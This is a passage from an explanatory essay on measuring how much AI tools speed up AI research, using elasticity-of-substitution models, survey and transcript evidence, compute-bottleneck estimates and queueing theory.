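If she completes $A_i$ units of task $i$ per hour, she does best by moving hours between tasks until one more hour would add the same value anywhere. The time she gives each task is then proportional to $a_i^{\sigma}A_i^{\sigma-1}$, and an hour of her work is worth $\left(\sum_i a_i^{\sigma}A_i^{\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$. Each term's share of that sum is the share of time $p_i$ that she spent on the task before AI. Making the task $s_i$ times faster multiplies its term by $s_i^{\sigma-1}$. Dividing the new value by the old one gives

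$$M = \left(\sum_i p_i\, s_i^{\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

For a researcher who spent 40% of her time coding before AI made it 5 times faster, the results are:

| σ | Time spent coding afterwards | Gain in value | Upper bound, from the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1.65 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 77% | 2.60 | 4.08 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

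At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches $5^{0.4} = 1.90$. In this case she still spends 40% of her time coding, as in the example of the 13-day week. That week is therefore worth 1.90 ordinary weeks, although its work would have taken 2.6 weeks by hand.

The result is 2.6 again at σ = 2, but for a different reason. The formula becomes $\sum p_i s_i$, which has the same form as Gustafson's but uses the time shares from before AI. With AI, she spends 77% of her time coding, and Gustafson's formula gives 4.08 with that share. So anyone who puts shares from before AI into Gustafson's formula is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that σ is 2.

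We can work out σ from how people divided their time before and after AI. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, and they reported spending slightly less time on each category of task while producing considerably more. Nearly unchanged time shares would suggest that σ is close to 1. But the categories may be too broad. People might spend as long on "coding" as before but switch to the kinds of code that agents write fastest, while the old kinds may have hardly sped up. METR raises this objection to Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of how much the Claude chatbot raises productivity, and notes that a huge speedup on observed tasks is consistent with almost no gain in value.

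### Work that nobody would have done

When a task takes less time, people do more of it, so they save less time than they would have if their habits had stayed the same. This is called a *rebound effect*. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from his workplace. Colleagues have had AI draw a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, build a web page for watching long agent runs, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. His colleagues call these "Cadillac tasks" because they are luxuries that people take on only once AI has made them about as quick as ordinary tasks.

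Anthropic reports a much larger example. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

Four years of engineering is the wrong measure of what Anthropic gained from the fixes. Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened otherwise, and managers could have assigned someone to them if they had thought the fixes worth four years of that person's time. If managers would have been willing to spend only three months on them, counting the fixes as four years of work overstates their value sixteenfold. Three months of value would still be an excellent return if the engineer spent only a week or two supervising. Managers may have underrated the problem, since companies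 often neglect maintenance. But even valuable API fixes may help customers more than research.

Cunningham explains the general error with an invention that turns lead into gold and makes gold 99% cheaper. Someone who never bought gold before might now spend 1% of her income on gold items. She has only replaced some steel and bronze, but she appears to be twice as rich if those items are valued at the old price, which would have taken her entire income. Cunningham and Whitfill show that if people did almost none of a kind of work before, the time it would have taken can exceed its value by any factor. One of them now uses an AI agent to build personal apps that would once have taken him months, and they don't count this as a massive increase in his productivity. He had written almost no such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

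A single σ can hide this. If demand for gold jumps only after the price has fallen a long way, σ is low at first and high later. Cunningham therefore recommends recording how much of a task people do at each cost, though nobody seems to have collected such data for AI research.

In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, staff estimated that, on average, 27% of the work they did with Claude was work no one would have done if Claude hadn't. Their examples included interactive dashboards, larger versions of existing projects, and exploration that would not have been worth doing by hand. The 27% is an average of rough guesses, because respondents chose from five answers that each covered 20 percentage points. They also had to decide for themselves whether to count hours, tasks or lines of code.

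METR (2026) found a higher share in its analysis of coding transcripts, but only for one employee. The employee would not have made three and a half of the eight code changes without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

In the 13-day week, the AI-assisted coding would have taken 10 days by hand. If 27% of it was work the researcher would not otherwise have done, and that extra work was worth nothing, her week was worth 10.3 ordinary days and the gain falls from 2.6 to 2.06. At 47%, the gain falls to 1.66. Extra work is usually worth something, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

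Careful survey wording can remove part of this bias. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, it asked about output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That rules out new projects, but not extra charts and tools within an old one. People can also overrate their gains when asked directly about value. METR examined seven people in its 2026 survey who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public results for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

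### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic says its engineers added 8 times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa used the formula for σ to estimate how much more valuable the researchers' work had become. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped only with coding.

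| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8× the code | Time spent coding afterwards | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The gain hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so producing 8 times as much code would require AI to make coding enormously faster, which frees plenty of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they code for most of the day, and a modest speedup is enough to produce that much. The gains agree this closely partly by luck, because σ matters least when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to 8.

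Kwa also concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Anything lower would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and that researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. Under his assumptions, σ cannot be zero, because code output could then at most double.

Kwa's result depends much more on p, the share of time that coding took before AI. At σ = 1 the gain is $8^p$, which is 2.83 if coding took half the time, 1.68 if it took a quarter, and 1.34 if it took the 14% found in one of the developer surveys in the last section. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

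The extra code may also be less valuable per line. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the gain fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in lines is a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for length, and the gain drops to between 1.84 and 2.08.

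Kwa's central estimate, which covers only labour, is about 2.5, and he mentions that others at METR disagree. The estimate seems reasonable if coding took half of researchers' time and they chose their extra work well. If they wrote much of the code because it was fun, which he thinks is possible, the formula overstates the gain.

### The novelty bottleneck

Even when the extra work is useful and agents do nearly all of it, someone has to tell them what to do and check the results. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human effort this takes. A project consists of $E$ decisions. A fraction $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) are *novel*, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to spell it out at a cost of one unit of effort. Total human effort is

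$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the average effort per decision of checking the agent's work, correcting it, and dividing the project into pieces the agent can handle.

Better agents make fewer mistakes, so people spend less effort checking and correcting their work. But a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more capable one. With a perfect agent that needed no supervision, they would still spend 0.30. If a person working alone spends 1 unit per decision, agents can make her at most 1/0.30 = 3.3 times as productive, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives.

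Liang links the model to Gustafson's argument: people can use agents to take on more routine work in the same time, but this doesn't speed up their exploration of new ideas. Under his numbers, the added work can even reduce that exploration. With the ordinary agent, 100 units of human effort cover about 119 decisions, of which 36 are novel. If the researcher adds routine work until only 10% of the decisions are novel, each decision takes 0.38 units on average, and the same effort covers about 265 decisions, of which only 27 are novel. Her output more than doubles, but she explores fewer new ideas because she spends time checking and fixing the routine work.

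Some routine work is still worth doing even though it involves few novel decisions. For example, repeating an experiment ten times may show that a promising result was due to chance. The model counts decisions but doesn't measure their value.

It also can't prove that human effort must keep pace with the size of a project. Liang admits that this part is essentially bookkeeping, because if each decision takes a fixed amount of effort on average, total effort has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. His simulations make the same assumption, so they can't test it.

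Effort might grow more slowly than the size of the project because decisions aren't independent. An instruction such as "use the same settings as in the last paper" can settle hundreds of them at once. Liang accepts this possibility but expects the difference to be small in practice.

He also assumes that people have to inspect a fixed share of the output, which isn't true when a computer can score it. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. Running more experiments took little extra human effort, as Liang's model allows when the goal is fully specified and a machine can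 check the result. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models, so someone still had to decide what to try next.

Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that agents don't learn during a task. If the chance that a decision is novel were inversely proportional to the number already made, a person would have to spell out only about 7 of the first 1,000 decisions instead of 300. He wrote in March 2026 that no system had shown this, though agents can reread earlier instructions in the same session.

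The novel share also shrinks as models improve. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model judged the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. AI could therefore take over some of these decisions, but researchers would still have to recognise which ones.

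Liang cites METR's early-2025 trial as support, arguing that AI slowed the developers down because their tasks were new to it. Unfamiliar tools or weaker models could explain the slowdown just as well. A better test would count how often researchers step in as their projects grow. Under Liang's model, a project with ten times as many experiments needs ten times as many interventions. If it needs only two or three times as many, researchers can gain far more from enlarging their projects than he predicts.

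## Can more research labour make up for limited computing power?

Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain covers only researchers' labour, but their experiments also need chips.

Limited compute can hold research back more than a slow task does, because people can move the hours they save to other work but can't use them to get more chips. When AI makes coding 5 times faster, the researcher who codes for 2 days a week and spends 3 on everything else can move about 1.4 days a week from coding to the rest, and she gets through 1.47 times as much of both. But if the rest consists of training runs on chips that are already busy all week, and every program she writes needs as much chip time as before, the company finishes no more experiments than it did without AI.

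A company can buy more chips in the long run. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But the number of chips a company can get depends mostly on money, factories and electricity, so the research progress multiplier holds compute fixed.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists use a *production function* to describe how inputs combine. Let $L$ be research labour and $E$ experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of what the company would have without AI. If its AI tools are worth as much as quadrupling its labour, then $L = 4$ and $E = 1$. The constant-elasticity production function gives the pace of research as

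$$R = \left(a\,L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)\,E^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of labour. This is the formula from the last section with two inputs instead of many tasks. Here σ measures how easily labour replaces compute, and nobody can move anything from $L$ to $E$.

At σ = 0 the inputs are strict complements, and $R$ is whichever of $L$ and $E$ is smaller. Extra labour alone then adds nothing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes

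$$R = L^{a}E^{1-a}$$

which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Each doubling of labour then speeds up research by the same factor, $2^a$, however much labour the company already has. Above σ = 1, labour replaces compute so easily that enough of it could make up for almost any shortage of chips.

When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour speeds up research, but only up to a ceiling. Suppose $a = 0.55$, labour quadruples and compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, research proceeds at $1/(0.55/4 + 0.45) = 1.70$ times its original pace. With unlimited labour, the first term in the denominator would vanish and the pace would reach $1/0.45 = 2.2$ times the original. The table gives the results for other values.

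| σ | Labour × 1.5 | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.70 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 2.02 | 6.60 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.14 | 12.6 | None |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.40 | 35.4 | None |

If AI increases research labour by 50%, research goes about 1.2 times as fast for any σ of at least 0.2. If AI multiplies labour by 100, research could go 1.22 to 35 times as fast, depending on σ. So people can agree about the effect of today's AI tools and still disagree enormously about the effect of much better ones.

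The *labour exponent* is the percentage by which research progress rises when labour rises by 1% and compute is fixed. At the starting point it is 0.55 in every row except the first, where adding labour alone never helps. It stays at 0.55 as labour grows only in the Cobb-Douglas case. Once labour has quadrupled, another 1% raises progress by 0.23% at σ = 0.5 and by 0.005% at σ = 0.2, because the company already has nearly all the labour it can use with its chips.

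### Weak links

Economists call an essential input or task that lags behind the others a *weak link*. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI and economic growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises their argument that rapid progress in some tasks can't keep the whole economy accelerating while other essential tasks lag. The lagging tasks take up a growing share of total cost and eventually determine how fast the economy grows.

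Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes a similar argument about research. He treats a research project as a set of complementary tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on each other. A small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If 20% of the budget goes on machines, making them 1% better speeds up research by 0.2%. This effect shrinks as the machines improve and grows as they take over more tasks.

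In this model, a laboratory can move its budget freely between people and machines. Suppose σ = 0.5 and AI becomes unlimited at half the tasks. The laboratory moves all its money to the other half, does twice as much of each of those tasks, and progresses 4 times as fast. If those tasks were experiments on a fixed stock of chips, extra money couldn't increase them, and the laboratory would progress at most twice as fast. A weak link therefore limits progress more when the laboratory can't buy more of it.

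Few of the σ values used in this debate come from AI laboratories. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually put σ between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. He uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But his model covers the compute that runs AI workers and leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments. How easily a factory can replace workers with machines may also be a poor guide to how easily a researcher can replace a training run with more thought.

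The choice matters because the ceiling is sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a version of the formula with σ at about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make AI software progress about 30 times faster. With equal weights on labour and compute, reducing σ to 0.5 would lower the ceiling from 32 times to 2.

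The formula also limits how much extra compute can speed up research. If σ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.55, a company with unlimited chips and no extra staff could do research at most $1/0.55 = 1.8$ times as fast. If that seems implausibly low, there is reason to doubt the matching limit on extra labour too. The formula may also fit small changes but fail for very large ones, since laboratories with far more of one input would probably find new ways to use it.

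### Estimating the labour exponent from spending

A company's spending can give a rough estimate of the labour exponent, even if nobody knows σ. Suppose a laboratory spends $55 million on researchers and $45 million on experiment compute, and that this split gives it the most progress for its budget. An extra dollar then buys the same progress whether it goes to researchers or compute, because otherwise the laboratory could progress faster by shifting money from one to the other. Adding 1% to the research staff costs $0.55 million and adding 1% to compute costs $0.45 million, so their effects are in the ratio 55 to 45. If 1% more of both gives 1% more research, the staff account for 0.55% and the compute for 0.45%, so the labour exponent is about 0.55.

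*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of inputs. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. If σ = 1 and labour's exponent is one third, quadrupling labour would make research 1.59 times as fast, compared with 2.14 times if the exponent is 0.55.

The argument fails if the laboratory can't buy what it wants. During a chip shortage, it might want twice as many chips at the going price but be unable to get them. An extra chip would then be worth more than it costs, so compute's share of spending would understate its importance, and labour's share would overstate the labour exponent. A shortage of good researchers would bias the estimate the other way. The laboratory may also misjudge what it needs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that cost shares would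 then still reflect what the laboratory believes each input is worth, which is useful but weaker evidence.

Diminishing returns also lower the exponent. Suppose 1% more labour and 1% more computing power together yield only 0.7% more progress, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. A labour share of 55% then implies an exponent of $0.55 \times 0.7 = 0.385$. If the exponent stayed constant, quadrupling labour would make research 1.71 times as fast.

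AI agents complicate the accounting because they do the work of staff but are billed as compute. If the laboratory above also spends $20 million on running agents, labour makes up 63% of its spending if agents count as labour and 46% if they count as compute. Estimates of the value of extra labour, whether human or AI, should count agents as labour. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running agents.

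On its own, an accurate cost share can help to predict the effect of a small change, such as a 10% rise in labour, but predicting the effect of a tenfold increase also requires σ.

### What companies did when chips got cheaper

We can also estimate σ from past spending, because companies change what they buy when prices change. Suppose compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is above 1, companies buy so much more compute that its share of their spending rises despite the lower price. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays the same, and if σ is below 1, it falls. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes in its growth model that σ between scientists and compute is 1, and uses compute's share of spending to test that assumption.

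Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI that improves itself could keep accelerating without more chips, which is much less likely if σ is below 1. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will choose

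$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 4 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to their data, with a separate constant for each company.

The study took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and of OpenAI in its early years, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. The only data on research compute came from one report, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, so the study assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year.

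Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, quadrupling labour in the example above would make research about 2.5 times as fast, and the speedup from adding labour would have no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that experiments must grow along with the models. If a company has 10 times as many chips but its largest model also takes 10 times as much compute, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. They replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error. At σ = 0, extra labour would add nothing without more full-size experiments.

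Both results come from the same spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if the two were substitutes. But models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive when they can't easily replace it.

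The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute makes it hard to choose between the two estimates. It means the baseline really measures how much training compute companies used per employee. Companies may have trained bigger models because those sold better, not because chips were replacing researchers. In the other version, the number of full-size experiments per year is always a third, which Whitfill and Wu admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. That version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weak evidence for it because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

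The baseline estimate is also less robust than it looks. It stayed above 2 when they dropped 2024 or used only DeepMind, and fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020. But it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that extra labour eventually runs into a ceiling. The estimate that counts full-size experiments stayed close to or below zero in all these checks, perhaps partly because it always relied on the same assumption.

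Prices may not have caused the changes in spending, either. If researchers learned to make better use of chips, companies might have paid them more and also given each of them more compute, which would look like substituting compute for researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using only pay differences that came from local wages for skilled workers, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. The correction helps with the wage problem but not with the missing data on research compute. For now, σ could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to well above 1.

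### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, describe three ways a company could collect better data. It could randomly give its research teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be the most convincing test but an expensive one. It could vary AI labour instead of human labour, which would cost less. Or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

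The three survey questions work because the answers fit together differently for each σ. These are the answers that perfectly informed managers would give if $a$ were 0.55, together with the effect of a tenfold increase in labour:

| σ | Twice the labour | Twice the compute | Both | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 2 | 3.55 |
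| 2 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 2 | 4.79 |

At σ = 1, multiplying the first two answers gives the third, $1.46 \times 1.37 = 2$. At σ = 0.5, the product is only 1.78, because each input is less useful without the other. At σ = 2, the product is 2.12.

But managers would have to be very precise to distinguish 1.38 from 1.46, and people misjudge AI's effect on their own work by far more than that. Asking about ten times the labour would distinguish the possibilities much better, though few managers have seen an increase that large. A randomised trial that made only small changes would have a similar problem. Cutting some teams' compute to a tenth might be more practical than giving other teams ten times as many researchers, and would show just as clearly whether people can work around a shortage of chips.

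### What companies use their research chips for

Training slightly smaller models for release would have freed up very little compute for experiments at OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and estimated that roughly a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI had skipped those runs altogether, it would have had only about 11% more compute for the rest of its R&D.

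The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch AI's total is uncertain because it relies on investor documents prepared before the year ended. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the estimated number of chips ranged from 40,000 to 100,000, and the estimated length of the run from 90 to 165 days.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They warn that these are shares of spending, not of calculations performed. Chips do less work per dollar during research because they sit idle between runs or because jobs fail and need debugging.

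These estimates also show how rough Whitfill and Wu's assumption was. If a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to final runs, the rest was 9 times as large as the final runs rather than a third as large. An error that was the same every year wouldn't change their estimates of σ. But if experiments' share of compute grew or shrank over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

More recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that compute is scarce but doesn't show how much this slows research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Faster coding could explain the increase, but OpenAI's stock of chips also grew a great deal over the same period.

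OpenAI created a small natural experiment in August 2026 when it restricted, for security reasons, where its researchers could run Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, the chips allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses waiting for the chips, which is what we would expect if compute was limiting their work. But they may also have had less valuable projects that they would run only when chips became free.

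AI agents now compete with experiments for hardware. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top 10% of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Producing that output presumably costs OpenAI less.

Suppose a company gives a tenth of its experiment compute to agents, and the agents quadruple its research labour. With $a = 0.55$ as before, research at σ = 1 goes 2.04 times as fast, only slightly less than the 2.14 it would reach if experiments kept all their compute. At σ = 0.2 the multiplier falls from 1.22 to 1.10, so the company loses more than half of its gain. At σ = 0 research slows down by 10%, because compute is the only thing limiting it.

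### Ideas that work only at large scale

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model by testing a small one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a central point of disagreement over whether better algorithms alone could make AI progress explosive. If an idea's benefit appears only in a large model, researchers with only a few chips can't detect it, however well they code.

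Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence that some ideas are of this kind. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimates that the efficiency of algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates would cut the compute needed for a given result about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest.

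This affects the multiplier in two ways. Researchers need larger experiments to find the ideas that matter most, so limited compute slows them more. And some apparent algorithmic progress may come from larger training runs rather than new discoveries. Suppose a method saves half the compute in a small model and nine tenths in a large one. A company that discovered it years ago and then trained ever larger models would appear to be making its algorithms more efficient every year, even if its researchers had found nothing new. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such methods may account for much of the measured gain.

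Faster researchers wouldn't speed up that part. On the extreme assumption that the whole difference between 1.5 and 2.5 comes from larger runs, discovery accounts for $\ln 1.5/\ln 2.5 = 44\%$ of algorithmic progress at the largest scale. Doubling the pace of discovery would then make algorithmic progress only 1.44 times as fast. Discovery's true share is probably higher, because some of the difference may come from new ideas that work best in large models.

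### How small experiments and better planning help

More labour can still make up for limited compute if it helps researchers choose what to run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 full-size experiments a month and enough staff to prepare 100 ideas, of which 10 work. AI then lets the staff prepare several times as many ideas, so they first test each one with a hundredth of the compute and run only those that pass at full size. Suppose every good idea passes the small test, and so does a fifth of the bad ones. Each idea then takes an average of 0.29 full-size experiments' worth of compute, so with the same chips the company can try 345 ideas a month and find 34 or 35 that work, more than three times as many as before.

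If half of the good ideas show no benefit at small scale, the company discards them after the small test. It can then try 417 ideas but finds only about 21 that work, which is still twice as many as before. Over time, though, it might miss the ideas that matter most for its largest models. The calculation leaves this out because it counts all good ideas as equal.

Companies already run small tests, so they have less to gain than this example suggests. They could gain more if they learned to predict full-size results from smaller tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed. It notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and might find better methods with more work. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's paper includes a number for how far small tests stretch a company's compute. If a test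 at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, this number would be 1,000. They assume that it stays constant, but if AI labour raised it, that labour would be substituting for compute.

The amount researchers learn from each unit of compute might have to rise quickly just to keep a shortage from getting worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train models has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while the number of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year. If a company's experiment compute grew by 3.3 times a year and its largest training run by 4.5, the number of full-size experiments it could run would fall by 27% each year. Small tests would have to become 36% more informative per unit of compute every year to make up for that. A company could also let its largest runs grow more slowly, as it may have to if chips remain scarce.

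AI may also help by making each experiment cheaper to run, which a later section discusses.

Companies that follow the leaders offer a rough test of whether knowledge can replace experiments. They can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the behaviour of other companies' models, so they should need fewer experiments of their own and could spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share more than twice as large as OpenAI's, but that Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one family of video models. Without the final runs for those models, its share would be about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on the video models.

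## Where do reviews, compute queues and decisions hold up the work?

When chips are scarce, an experiment that is ready to run has to wait until someone else's ends. Afterwards it may wait again for a reviewer or a manager's decision. Amdahl's law leaves out these queues because it describes one project at a time, whereas a laboratory runs many projects that compete for the same chips and people.

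### A line of stages

Suppose a team's experiments pass through three stages. Its engineers can code 5 experiments a week, its share of the cluster (a large group of linked chips) can run 6, and its reviewers can check the results of 8. The team's *throughput*, the number of experiments it finishes per week, is 5, because no stage can pass on more than it receives.

If AI makes coding 5 times faster, the engineers can code 25 experiments a week. The cluster still runs 6, so the team finishes 6 and the multiplier is 6/5 = 1.2. In general, if stage $i$ can handle $k_i$ experiments a week and AI makes it $s_i$ times faster,

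$$M = \frac{\min_i (s_i k_i)}{\min_i k_i}$$

A coding speedup of 1.2 would have raised this team's throughput as much as a speedup of 5. If the cluster could run 30 experiments a week and the reviewers could check 40, the speedup of 5 would raise throughput fivefold. The stages work on different experiments at the same time, so time spent on one stage doesn't reduce the throughput of another.

The formula assumes each stage has a fixed capacity. This is truer of chips than of people, because an engineer who finishes her coding early can help check results.

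Extra code can even reduce output. Wang argues that agents can propose more chip designs than engineers and testing tools can check, which reduces the number of accepted changes. The same could happen to the team's reviewers, who check 8 experiments a week. They would accept 6 if three quarters of the experiments they received were sound, but only 4 if agents sent them many more experiments and only half were sound.

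### How queues grow

In 1961 the operations researcher John Little proved a rule that links the amount of work in progress to the time each item takes:

$$N = \lambda W$$

Here $N$ is the average number of items in the process, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per week, and $W$ is the average number of weeks each item spends there. The rule holds for almost any process in which, over the long run, as many items leave as arrive. If a team finishes 6 experiments a week and has 12 in progress, each takes 2 weeks on average. If faster coding leads the team to keep 60 in progress while the cluster still finishes 6 a week, the average rises to 10 weeks.

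Little's law doesn't explain why work accumulates. For that we need a model of the queue, and the simplest has one reviewer who takes code changes in the order they arrive. The changes arrive at random moments, and the time each review takes also varies at random. If she can handle μ (mu) changes a day and λ arrive, the average time from submission to approval is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

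The table shows results for a reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day. Her *utilisation* is the share of that capacity in use.

| Changes arriving per day | Utilisation | Average time to approval | Average number of changes with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

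A review takes only a tenth of a day of work, and the change spends the rest of its time in review waiting. At 10 changes a day, the reviewer has just enough time on average. But she can't recover the hours she spent idle when there was nothing to review, so the backlog tends to grow for as long as changes keep arriving at that rate.

A team can therefore finish more work while each piece takes longer. Suppose a project needs ten code changes, each building on the one before. Without AI, each change takes 1 day to write and 0.2 days to get through review, so the project takes 12 days. AI makes writing 5 times faster, and the whole team now sends the reviewer 9 changes a day instead of 5. Each change in this project then takes 0.2 days to write and 1 day to get through review. The team finishes 80% more changes, but the project still takes 12 days.

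Irregular arrivals make the wait longer. The mathematician John Kingman, also in 1961, found an approximation for the average wait before a review starts:

$$W_q \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \times \tau$$

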